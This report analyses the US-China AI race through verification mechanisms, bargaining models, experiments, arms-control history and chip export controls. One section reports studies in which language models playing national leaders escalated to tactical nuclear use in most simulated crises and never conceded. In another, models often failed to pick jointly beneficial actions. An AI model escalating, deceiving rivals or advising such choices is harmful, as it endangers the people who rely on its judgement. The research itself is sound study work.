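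Model weights are even harder to inspect. An inspector could obtain a model by copying its weights, something that isn't possible with a missile in a silo. A developer could also keep a second copy elsewhere, so inspecting one site could never prove that a state had given up a model.

The terms of an agreement affect how much monitoring it needs. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons requires less scrutiny than a total ban, because a few hidden weapons would matter less. Similarly, a hidden AI model would bring less advantage if both countries could keep powerful models. Even a limit would restrict civilian uses, though, and Vaynman and Volpe (2023) emphasise in *Dual Use Deception* that states don't want to give up valuable peaceful uses of a technology.

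### What inspectors could check today

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates government inspections of declared data centres, chip factories and chip stores as "currently deployable", but they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding kind of audit would add short-notice visits, destructive tests on hardware samples and continuous monitoring designed to catch active deception. The researchers who proposed that standard do not think it is feasible yet.

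Authorities can also check where chips go. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes independent audits of whether exporters have investigated their customers, a method it rates as relatively established and not invasive. The paper suggests using export controls to test methods that a later AI treaty might need. Governments would still have to punish the violations these methods detect.

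Finding out what the chips are doing is more difficult. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the traffic in and out of a data centre as hashes, short codes computed from the data. A hash changes if the data change, but it does not reveal them. The operator would later have to show that its declared programs match the recorded hashes. This could ease the trade-off between transparency and security, because the inspecting state would not have to keep a readable copy of the traffic. However, the method is still a proposal, it covers only data centres that the inspectors know about, and they would need further checks to establish that the declared programs were allowed.

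*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which considers cheating by well-resourced governments, focuses on limits to the computing power used in training. It treats these limits as a proxy for safety because inspectors could not simply measure whether a model was safe, and researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to say what a better rule would require.

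Better algorithms could weaken a limit on computing power, so *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how to verify limits on research itself. It lists 28 candidate methods, including whistleblowers, search warrants, reviews of training code and ordinary intelligence gathering. Some are not ready for use, and Scher warns that others may prove undesirable. So governments could verify a limit on large, declared data centres fairly soon, but not a ban on dangerous research.

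### Sharing technology with a laggard that leaves the race

An agreement can also give the laggard something to lose. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, analyses a pact in which the leader shares some of its technology and the laggard stops competing for the most powerful kind. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes and helps countries run them safely.

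In the model, each discovery brings a benefit of α in every later period. The leader gets the full benefit while it alone has the discovery, and each state gets half once both have it. Research subtracts 1 from a state's payoff per period and sometimes causes an accident that harms both states. Any new discovery may be the breakthrough that ends the race, after which the loser has κ subtracted from its payoff in every period.

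Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader discovers something, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the capability gap stays the same. If either state breaks the pact, both go back to racing. In the main example, α is 0.9, so each handover lowers the leader's payoff by 0.45 in every later period and raises the laggard's by the same amount. In return, the leader is certain to win and no longer suffers from the laggard's accidents.

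The further ahead the leader is, the less it needs the pact, because it would probably win anyway. The laggard finds the pact more attractive as it falls further behind. In the main example, only one gap suits both:

| Gap, in discoveries | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accepts | Prefers to race |
| 2 | Accepts | Accepts |
| 3 or more | Prefers to race | Accepts |

High stakes can make the pact easier to reach. If κ falls from 4 to 1 in this example, the leader refuses to share at any gap because it no longer fears defeat enough. If the benefits of ordinary discoveries are low, a laggard that is far enough behind stays out of the race, sometimes without any pact. If those benefits are very high, the states can't reach a deal at any gap.

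Paying the laggard to stay out of the race can fail where sharing technology would work. The gap would widen while the laggard was idle, until the leader could safely stop paying. A laggard that foresaw this would refuse the deal or break it early. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to threaten to race again. Stafford and Trager also find cases where the agreement holds even though the leader cannot tell whether the laggard is doing research in secret, for example if the breakthrough is far away or accidents would do great damage.

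The model is hard to apply to the United States and China because nobody knows how many months correspond to a gap of two discoveries. A more basic problem is that the laggard has to accept the leader's victory. The leader keeps the final breakthrough to itself, and the model ends there, so the pact offers no protection against a winner that uses its advantage to dominate others.

The nuclear precedent gives the idea some support. The United States and the Soviet Union first negotiated a treaty that would only have stopped the spread of nuclear weapons. Many non-nuclear countries objected, including several that American intelligence thought could build the weapons within a decade. The final Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 promised countries without the weapons access to peaceful nuclear technology. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, though about 40 are capable of building them.

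Stafford and Trager also report evidence against their reading. The historian Dane Swango argues that the United States had not committed to helping countries that gave up nuclear weapons, and that it shared technology with some that stayed outside the treaty. Some studies find that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, though one of them also finds that joining the treaty made a country less likely to start a weapons programme. Alliances probably mattered too, since a country under American protection had less need for its own bomb.

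The precedent is weaker for China because most of the countries that gave up nuclear weapons were not great powers, and the Soviet Union, the leader's main rival, kept its arsenal under the treaty. A pact in which China stayed out of the race would require far more of it than the treaty required of the Soviet Union.

### Sharing the gains

States could agree that the winner will share its gains after the race, instead of sharing technology during it. This would directly reduce the winner's advantage, by two units for each unit transferred. In the earlier example based on the model by Abraham and colleagues, the winner gets 100 and the loser 40, so the advantage is 60. If the winner hands over 10, the payoffs become 90 and 50, and the advantage falls to 40.

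With the transfer, the prisoner's dilemma also becomes a trust game at a lower loss from added danger, 12 instead of 18. If that loss is 15, the transfer turns the dilemma into a trust game without any inspections.

Two equal states lose nothing on average by agreeing to this, because each expects 70 from mutual restraint with or without the transfer. A leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning would expect 82 instead of 88, so it would agree only if avoiding a dangerous race were worth at least 6 to it.

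Such a promise matters most when one state gains a decisive advantage, but it is also hardest to enforce then, because the winner could refuse to pay. Patell and Guest found the same problem with promises not to exploit a lead. Money would also do little to reassure a government that feared conquest more than poverty. Governments could make the promise more credible by starting the transfers before anyone had won, for example by giving the rival a share of computing power or of the income from AI.

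### The talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during economic talks in September 2026, before Xi visited Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, called the exchanges candid and constructive. After the summit, both governments said they would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Trump also said the United States would not slow down. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, putting the US lead at a year or more.

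Shortly before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said the dialogue had been established. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. It is unclear whether the session planned for November took place.

The US and Chinese governments described the Shenzhen meeting of 19 November differently. Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said the agreement covered major military operations and would not affect competition between the two countries. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) does not mention this agreement, but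 includes Xi's call for human control of AI and closer coordination against its safety risks. On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", but he gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

As announced, these measures do not make cheating visible, remove the gain from it, or make losing less bad. The incident channel relies on each government to report its own accidents, so it would not expose a secret project, but it could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. Shared testing methods might help inspectors later if the two governments agree on limits that inspectors can check.

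The pledge on military decisions would be especially hard to verify. Inspectors would need to see how each country's command systems work, which is among the most useful secrets an enemy could learn. Neither government has announced a penalty for breaking the pledge.

The talks also do not offer China a share of the gains. Trump has refused to "open it up," which rules out a technology-sharing pact for now. His reason fits Stafford and Trager's model, in which a leader that is far ahead sees little need to share. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, a move China opposed.

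## How the models fare against experiments and history

Researchers cannot experiment on governments in an arms race, so the evidence on whether players behave as the models predict comes from small experiments, simulation games and older arms agreements. This evidence supports some parts of the models much better than others.

### An experiment with a small prize

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired strangers online and asked each to act for a company in a technological race. Their main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. In each round, both players chose simultaneously between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so nobody could plan for a final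 round. The average race lasted between nine and ten rounds.

Players also earned points in each round:

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

Whoever had moved furthest at the end received another 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared them. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe. For a player who had chosen it in every round, the chance was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

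| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices, from round two |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90 per cent than at 60, but they found no significant difference. People's attitudes to risk, measured by a choice between gambles before the race, did not predict their behaviour. The 10 per cent group did choose Unsafe more often, but the researchers added that group later, and 69 per cent of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group. The difference was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for nationality, age, sex and attitudes to risk.

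The best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's last move. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, the player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high. The models of repeated races rely on this kind of matching.

The paper's title reports its finding that players who fell behind took more risks. The level of risk and players' personal attitudes had no clear effect. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step by which a player trailed raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. This fits the model in which laggards gamble, but the evidence is thin. The result only just reached the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers excluded first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those in front were, if anything, more likely to do so again.

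Fernández Domingos and Han looked for the effects of position and of the rival's moves only after their original predictions had failed. In the type of regression they had planned, both effects fell just short of significance. Both ideas are therefore worth testing again, though there is more reason to believe that players match their rival's moves than that laggards gamble.

The payoffs may explain why people took so many risks in every group. Within a single round, both players earn more if both choose Unsafe than if both choose Safe, which makes the round a deadlock game rather than a prisoner's dilemma. One Unsafe choice is also enough to win the race against a rival who always chooses Safe. In a nine-round race, that single choice gives an expected 103 points if the maximum risk is 60 per cent and 99 if it is 90 per cent, while always choosing Safe gives 59. Raising the maximum risk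 from 60 to 90 per cent therefore hardly changes the benefit of choosing Unsafe once.

The experiment also left out shared catastrophe, since a setback harmed only the player who suffered it. A government that feared losing control of AI would have a reason for restraint that these players lacked. It would also have advisers and voters, and much more at stake than the players' £2.

### Games with governments in them

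Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise in which people play the American and Chinese governments and leading AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Companies usually raced one another, and in most games governments raced through companies they funded or supported. The two states raced each other directly in a large minority of games.

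In these games, blocs usually formed along national lines, and the losing bloc often used force to stop the winner from deploying its most powerful AI. This resembles the preventive attacks in the commitment-problem models. Players found cooperation difficult and often deceived each other, even after signing agreements to slow down. For example, a company would sign a treaty against advancing the frontier before safety research was complete, then continue in secret. Often several teams reached the most advanced AI on the same final turn, so there was no single winner.

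These games are weak evidence for how governments would behave. The findings rest on what three facilitators recalled when an outside specialist questioned them, and most of the patterns are reported without exact counts. The rules also produce some of the results. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early, so it is unsurprising that government policy kept falling behind. Dice usually decided whether the final AI was safe, so the frequency of disasters in the games does not indicate the real risk.

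The games are better at suggesting moves that a two-by-two table omits, such as stealing a rival's model, or backing a company in public while trying to restrain it in private. They also led the facilitators to think that a lasting agreement would have to guarantee the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments. Most race models cannot represent such a guarantee.

### Language models as players

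Two studies from 2026 replaced the human players with large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 scenarios based on known AI risks. In one scenario, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment while a rival makes the same decision. On average, the models failed to choose the action that was best for both players together in 39 per cent of cases.

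The next table shows how often some of the models chose the action that was best for both.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust game | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 91% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 54% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% | 77% |

Gemini 3 Flash cooperated far more in the trust game than in the prisoner's dilemma, as one might expect of a purely self-interested player. Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.2 cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma, where the incentive to cheat was stronger, so they were evidently not just maximising their own payoffs. Changes to the games, such as adding a mediator, improved outcomes by up to 31 per cent.

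In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three language models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises over 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match. Both sides made nuclear threats or displays in 95 per cent of games. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

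GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. This is consistent with the argument that restraint weakens near a known end, but the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne could not isolate the effect of the deadlines. There were also few games, and every game had a winner, which may have encouraged the models to treat the crisis as a contest.

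Both studies test language models, not governments. Leaders have faced several nuclear crises since 1945 without using a nuclear weapon, and in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 both John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev made concessions. A simulation with nuclear use in most games and no concessions is therefore a poor guide to what leaders do. It would be more informative about states if governments came to rely on language models for advice in a crisis.

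### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

Arms control provides evidence of how states behave when the stakes are real. In May 1972 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. It allowed each country two sites for defence against long-range missiles, with up to 100 interceptors at each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one. Both governments worried that a country with a good shield might strike first and survive the weakened retaliation. If one side built a shield, the other would build more missiles to overwhelm it.

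The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted thirty years. Interceptor sites and their huge radars took years to build, and satellites could see them. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide what those satellites were looking for. In 1983 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. The United States had meanwhile stayed in the treaty, and it could do so safely because an unfinished radar did not threaten its ability to retaliate.

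Models of repeated play would predict this, since each side could detect cheating long before it became decisive. But the two countries may also have had little reason to cheat. An attacker could overwhelm missile defences more cheaply than a defender could expand them, and the United States closed its only permitted site in 1976, a few months after completing it. Since it built less than the treaty allowed, it may hardly have needed the treaty. If so, the game was closer to harmony than to a prisoner's dilemma, and the treaty's success is weaker evidence of restraint in a race for a valuable prize.

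The limit also applied to only one kind of weapon, and both countries added thousands of warheads to their long-range missiles during the 1970s. By 2001 the United States was more worried about missiles from countries such as North Korea, and President George W. Bush announced that it would leave the treaty, which it did in June 2002. Restraint ended because one side's payoffs had changed, even though neither side had recently caught the other cheating.

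### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which governments began signing in April 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The United States had given up its programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its programme in secret, partly through Biopreparat, a network of institutes that claimed to do civilian research. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

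The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. A government that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth but could not prove it. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

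So a very large violation went on for most of two decades. In the simple calculation of when cheating pays, the chance of detection and the penalty should deter it, but both were close to zero. The activity was also easy to hide and looked like legitimate work, the features that Coe and Vaynman associate with failed arms control.

Mistrust seems to have played a part too. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he had believed the United States had its own secret programme until he visited American sites in 1991. If his superiors believed the same, the American decision to stop had not reassured them, because they could not check it. But some Soviet officials may have wanted the weapons whatever the Americans did, so we cannot tell from this case whether the two states were in a trust game or a prisoner's dilemma.

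The United States suffered little lasting harm from being the only side to hold back, since it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Holding back alone would be more dangerous in an AI race if secret work could produce a decisive advantage. The large data centres used to train AI resemble the radars in the first case, while research on better algorithms is closer to the laboratories in the second. Two cases cannot show how often agreements succeed, but they support the models' emphasis on the speed of detection and show that a government's signature on an agreement is weak evidence that it is complying.

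### Are both countries racing for the same prize?

Most of the models also assume that both states want the same thing, usually to be first to AGI or superintelligence. American policymakers often describe such a race. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, a leading Republican, Ted Cruz, and a leading Democrat, Maria Cantwell, both spoke of beating China (*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, 2025).

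American officials disagree about what winning would mean. David Sacks has said it means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". A contest for customers has no obvious end, and a country could win it with cheap, reliable products without being the first to develop the most powerful system.

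Chinese documents give AGI even less prominence. The AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive plan for AI, focuses on using AI across the economy and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer adds that Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralize control of the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would probably require.

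Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, he contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar argument, that many who promote the race story stand to gain from the investment and looser regulation it encourages.

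There is some evidence of this motive. OpenAI's comments on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an AGI Manhattan Project and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Transformer's article draws on a paper its author co-wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the two are not independent sources. A claim can also be true even if the company making it has a financial interest in it.

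Others think the race is real. In a paper for the Hoover Institution, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races that began with AI's recent rapid development, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. According to the introduction to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the race between leading AI powers is likely to intensify as they approach AGI.

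The heads of several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, say they are pursuing AGI, although they have much less money to spend on it than their American rivals. China may also have plans it has not published, just as the Soviet Union kept its biological weapons programme secret. An AGI project would be harder to hide, though, if it needed very large data centres.

The two countries could also end up racing without sharing a goal. Rendall and colleagues warn that the American story could push China into a race it has not yet joined. Transformer reports that a participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai said the Action Plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", had made it very hard for Chinese advocates of safety rules to argue their case.

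The model by Abraham and colleagues can show what happens if the two states value the prize differently. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that being first rather than second is worth 60 to the United States but only 20 to China. With the chances of winning from the earlier example, accelerating is worth 18 to the United States and 6 to China, and the added danger again lowers each country's payoff by 10. The United States therefore accelerates whatever China does. China would prefer that both keep to the baseline, but it accelerates because the United States does.

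In this example, the United States would keep racing even if it fully believed a Chinese promise of restraint. At the same level of danger, mutual restraint would become possible only if the difference between the values the United States places on being first and being second fell below about 33. An observer would see both countries racing and might conclude that both were determined to win.

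## Technological decoupling, chokepoints and export controls

The United States and China have both been trying to depend less on each other's technology. Technological decoupling means reducing technological ties with one particular economy. It is a matter of degree and often covers only a few technologies, so the United States can refuse to sell China its best AI chips and still buy Chinese phones. A total break would end all trade between the two economies. Decoupling also differs from diversification, which adds suppliers but may keep the old one, and from protectionism, which shields domestic producers from foreign competition in general, usually to save jobs or profits. In practice, the motives for decoupling and protectionism overlap, since a subsidy for a domestic chip factory benefits its owners whether or not it makes the country safer.

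### How far the two economies have separated

Trade figures are the easiest measure of decoupling to find, but they can overstate it. China supplied about 22 per cent of American goods imports in 2017 and about 13 per cent in 2024. But Laura Alfaro and Davin Chor, in *Global Supply Chains: The Looming "Great Reallocation"* (2023), found that as American buyers moved to countries such as Vietnam and Mexico, China increased its trade and investment there. Some Chinese parts therefore still reach the United States inside other countries' products.

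*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani and colleagues, 2024) uses records of which companies supply which to study American companies whose Chinese customers became subject to export controls. These suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including some that the controls did not cover. The paper finds no evidence that the suppliers moved their business home or to friendly countries instead.

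*Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2024) compares how often inventors in each country cite the other country's patents with how often they cite their own country's. By this measure, the two countries' technologies became steadily more integrated over the first two decades of the century. China's dependence on American technology rose in the first decade and fell in the second. Inventors can apparently keep learning from a rival country's published work during a trade dispute.

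These figures don't measure how much a cut-off would hurt, because that depends on what the buyer could use instead. For example, only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that can print the most advanced chips. A country might spend little on these machines and still be unable to replace them.

### How dependence becomes power

The economist Albert Hirschman explained how trade can give one state power over another in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). In the 1930s, Nazi Germany bought so much from its smaller neighbours in south-eastern Europe that they could not easily find other customers, while Germany could manage without any one of them. This imbalance gave Germany influence over them without using force. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) points out that Hirschman defined dependence by how well a country could replace a lost partner, as buyer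 and as seller, but that he and nearly everyone after him measured it by the volume of trade.

Hirschman also described a "supply effect", in which a country uses trade to stockpile resources and shift its business towards reliable partners. According to an article on interest.co.nz, today's efforts to become self-sufficient in semiconductors have the same motive.

Hirschman mainly studied pairs of countries. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) examines whole networks, such as the internet or the messaging system that banks use to arrange transfers. These networks tend to develop hubs, which have far more connections than other points. A state with legal authority over a hub can gather information from what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect.

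To exploit a hub it controls, a state also needs laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders. Farrell and Newman argue that the United States and its allies could monitor the bank messaging system and exclude countries from it. On the internet, the United States could collect information through American companies, but it had no domestic institutions for cutting other countries off.

The United States has built legal institutions to control the supply of advanced chips. Nvidia designs the leading AI chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. The United States claims legal authority over many foreign-made chips if their makers used American technology or tools. A factory in Taiwan can therefore need an American licence to supply a customer in China.

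A state has a chokepoint only if the buyer has no other route. According to *Hosting is not capturing* (2026), diversification is the structural defence, but it makes a country somewhat less efficient because the spare capacity isn't needed in normal times.

### Why a threat can destroy its own power

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models how other countries respond to a dominant power, or hegemon. In the model, every government first sets its economic policies, such as subsidies or limits on imports. The hegemon then makes demands of foreign companies and threatens to cut off those that refuse. Finally, the companies comply or are cut off, and production takes place.

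Let V be what a company earns with access to the hegemon's product, Vᵒ what it earns without it, and T the cost of the hegemon's demands. It complies if

V − T ≥ Vᵒ.

The hegemon therefore demands T = V − Vᵒ, which leaves the company with only Vᵒ. The company's own country gains nothing from the foreign product, however useful that product is. The country gains only by raising Vᵒ, so it develops an alternative.

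Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country earns 100 with the foreign product. Its home alternative would yield 60 if local companies used it enough to improve it, but only 40 if they neglected it. If the country relies on the foreign product, the hegemon can demand 60, because the country's neglected alternative would yield only 40. If the country bans the foreign product, it keeps 60. It therefore decouples, even though the total value falls from 100 to 60, and the hegemon loses all its power over it.

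The hegemon can avoid this by committing to demand less. If it could credibly promise to take only 20, the country would keep 80 and go on buying, and the hegemon would get 20 instead of nothing. Clayton and colleagues interpret international organisations partly as rules that a powerful country accepts because they keep others dependent on it.

Full decoupling is an extreme result of Clayton and colleagues' simplest model, which is about financial services. In their general model, countries only tend toward it. The model also assumes a single hegemon that wants concessions and would rather keep selling. American chip controls instead aim mainly to deny China computing power, which gives China even more reason to build an alternative. Unlike the countries facing the model's hegemon, China can also make threats of its own. Clayton and colleagues estimate that American power over other countries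 comes largely from finance, while China's comes almost entirely from manufacturing.

Their estimates also show why a small alternative supplier can matter a lot. If a hegemon withdraws a share ω of the foreign supply of an input, the effective price of that supply rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − ω))^(1/(σ − 1)),

where σ measures how easily buyers can replace one foreign supplier with another. The next table applies the formula with the paper's values, 1.78 for finance and 6 for goods and other services.

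| Share withdrawn | Price multiplies by, finance | Price multiplies by, goods and other services |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| 80% | 7.9 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 19 | 1.6 |
| 95% | 47 | 1.8 |

If a buyer of financial services got 20 per cent of its foreign supply from elsewhere, instead of 10 per cent, the price it faced after a cut-off would be less than half as high. Clayton and colleagues conclude that countries could gain much of the security they want by diversifying a few critical inputs, without separating their economies more broadly. Their data group chips with all other goods, so the results do not measure American power over chips. Advanced chips are probably much harder to replace than the average good.

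### When a substitute is worth building

A buyer has to decide whether to pay for a substitute before it knows whether it will need one. Suppose that a cut-off would cost it 12 a year for ten years, or 120 in total, and that a substitute costs 40. If it sees a probability p of a cut-off, its expected loss without a substitute is 120p. It builds the substitute if

120p > 40, or p > 1/3.

This leaves out discounting and assumes that the substitute is ready in time, works as well as the original, and would come too late if the buyer started after the cut-off. Changing these assumptions, or the terms on which the seller trades, moves the threshold:

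- If the buyer could finish a substitute four years after a cut-off, waiting would cost it 48 in losses plus 40 for the substitute. Building early is then worth it only if p is above 45 per cent.
- If the substitute prevented only half the loss, p would have to be above 67 per cent.
- If the seller also withheld the tools needed to build the substitute, raising its cost to 100, p would have to be above 83 per cent.
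- If the seller went on supplying a weaker version, so that a cut-off cost only 3 a year, the total loss would be 30. The buyer would not build a substitute even if it were certain of the cut-off.

Two buyers in this position can decouple although both prefer trade. Suppose that each of two countries supplies something the other needs. While both are dependent, each fears retaliation, so each sees only a 20 per cent chance that the other will cut it off. If one country builds a substitute, it no longer has to fear retaliation, and the other's risk of a cut-off rises to 50 per cent. The expected payoffs, with each country's own payoff first, are:

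| | Other stays dependent | Other builds a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| **Stays dependent** | −24, −24 | −60, −40 |
| **Builds a substitute** | −40, −60 | −40, −40 |

This is a stag hunt, or assurance game. Both countries are best off if neither builds substitutes, but each will build them if it expects the other to. A country should stay dependent only if it is at least 56 per cent sure that the other will too. Once both have built substitutes, they will also want their own companies to use them, since a chip factory without customers soon falls behind. Trade in both products then shrinks, though neither country wanted it to.

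Clayton and colleagues describe another way in which separation can lead to more separation. Some products, such as payment systems, are more useful when more people use them. When a country leaves a shared system, the system becomes less valuable to the remaining countries, so they have less reason to stay. The same is probably true of the software that developers write for a particular make of AI chip.

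### American controls from 2022 to 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China on 7 October 2022. Its rule covered chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. It also covered chipmaking equipment and American help for advanced Chinese chip factories.

Nvidia responded by designing chips for China that computed quickly but exchanged data more slowly. BIS closed this loophole a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains that BIS replaced the limit on connection speed with one on performance density, roughly a chip's computing power relative to its size. BIS also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop companies from sending chips through them to China, and restricted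 more kinds of chipmaking equipment, apparently to match Japanese and Dutch rules.

In December 2024, BIS tightened its controls on chipmaking equipment and extended American authority over equipment made abroad (*Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions*, 2024). It also restricted high-bandwidth memory, which supplies AI chips with data.

The Biden administration then tried to control where AI chips went. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published in January 2025, introduced worldwide licensing for advanced chips and a new control on the weights of some advanced closed models, with fewer restrictions for eighteen favoured countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It also warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world risked violating American law, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI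 Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025).

Policy towards China changed direction more than once. In April 2025 the administration restricted the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and in July it said it would allow sales again. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips, including Nvidia's H200, which is considerably more powerful than the H20. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) limit sales of each product to China and Macau to half the volume shipped to customers in the United States. An independent laboratory must also test every shipment, and the final recipient must prevent unauthorised remote access.

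### Closing the rental route

None of these rules clearly stopped a Chinese company from renting computing power abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Chinese companies could not buy the best American chips but could apparently rent time on them in other countries' data centres. It adds that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the ten largest importers of AI chips. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia was adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity within a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He attributed a lot of it to ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

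In May 2026, BIS reminded exporters in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that, since November 2023, a company headquartered in China has needed a licence wherever it operates. But the guidance concerned deliveries of chips to Chinese companies, and companies that rent computing power do not take delivery of chips.

The November 2026 rule addresses renting directly. BIS (2026) says it will stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipping chips. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule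 Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is American-owned.

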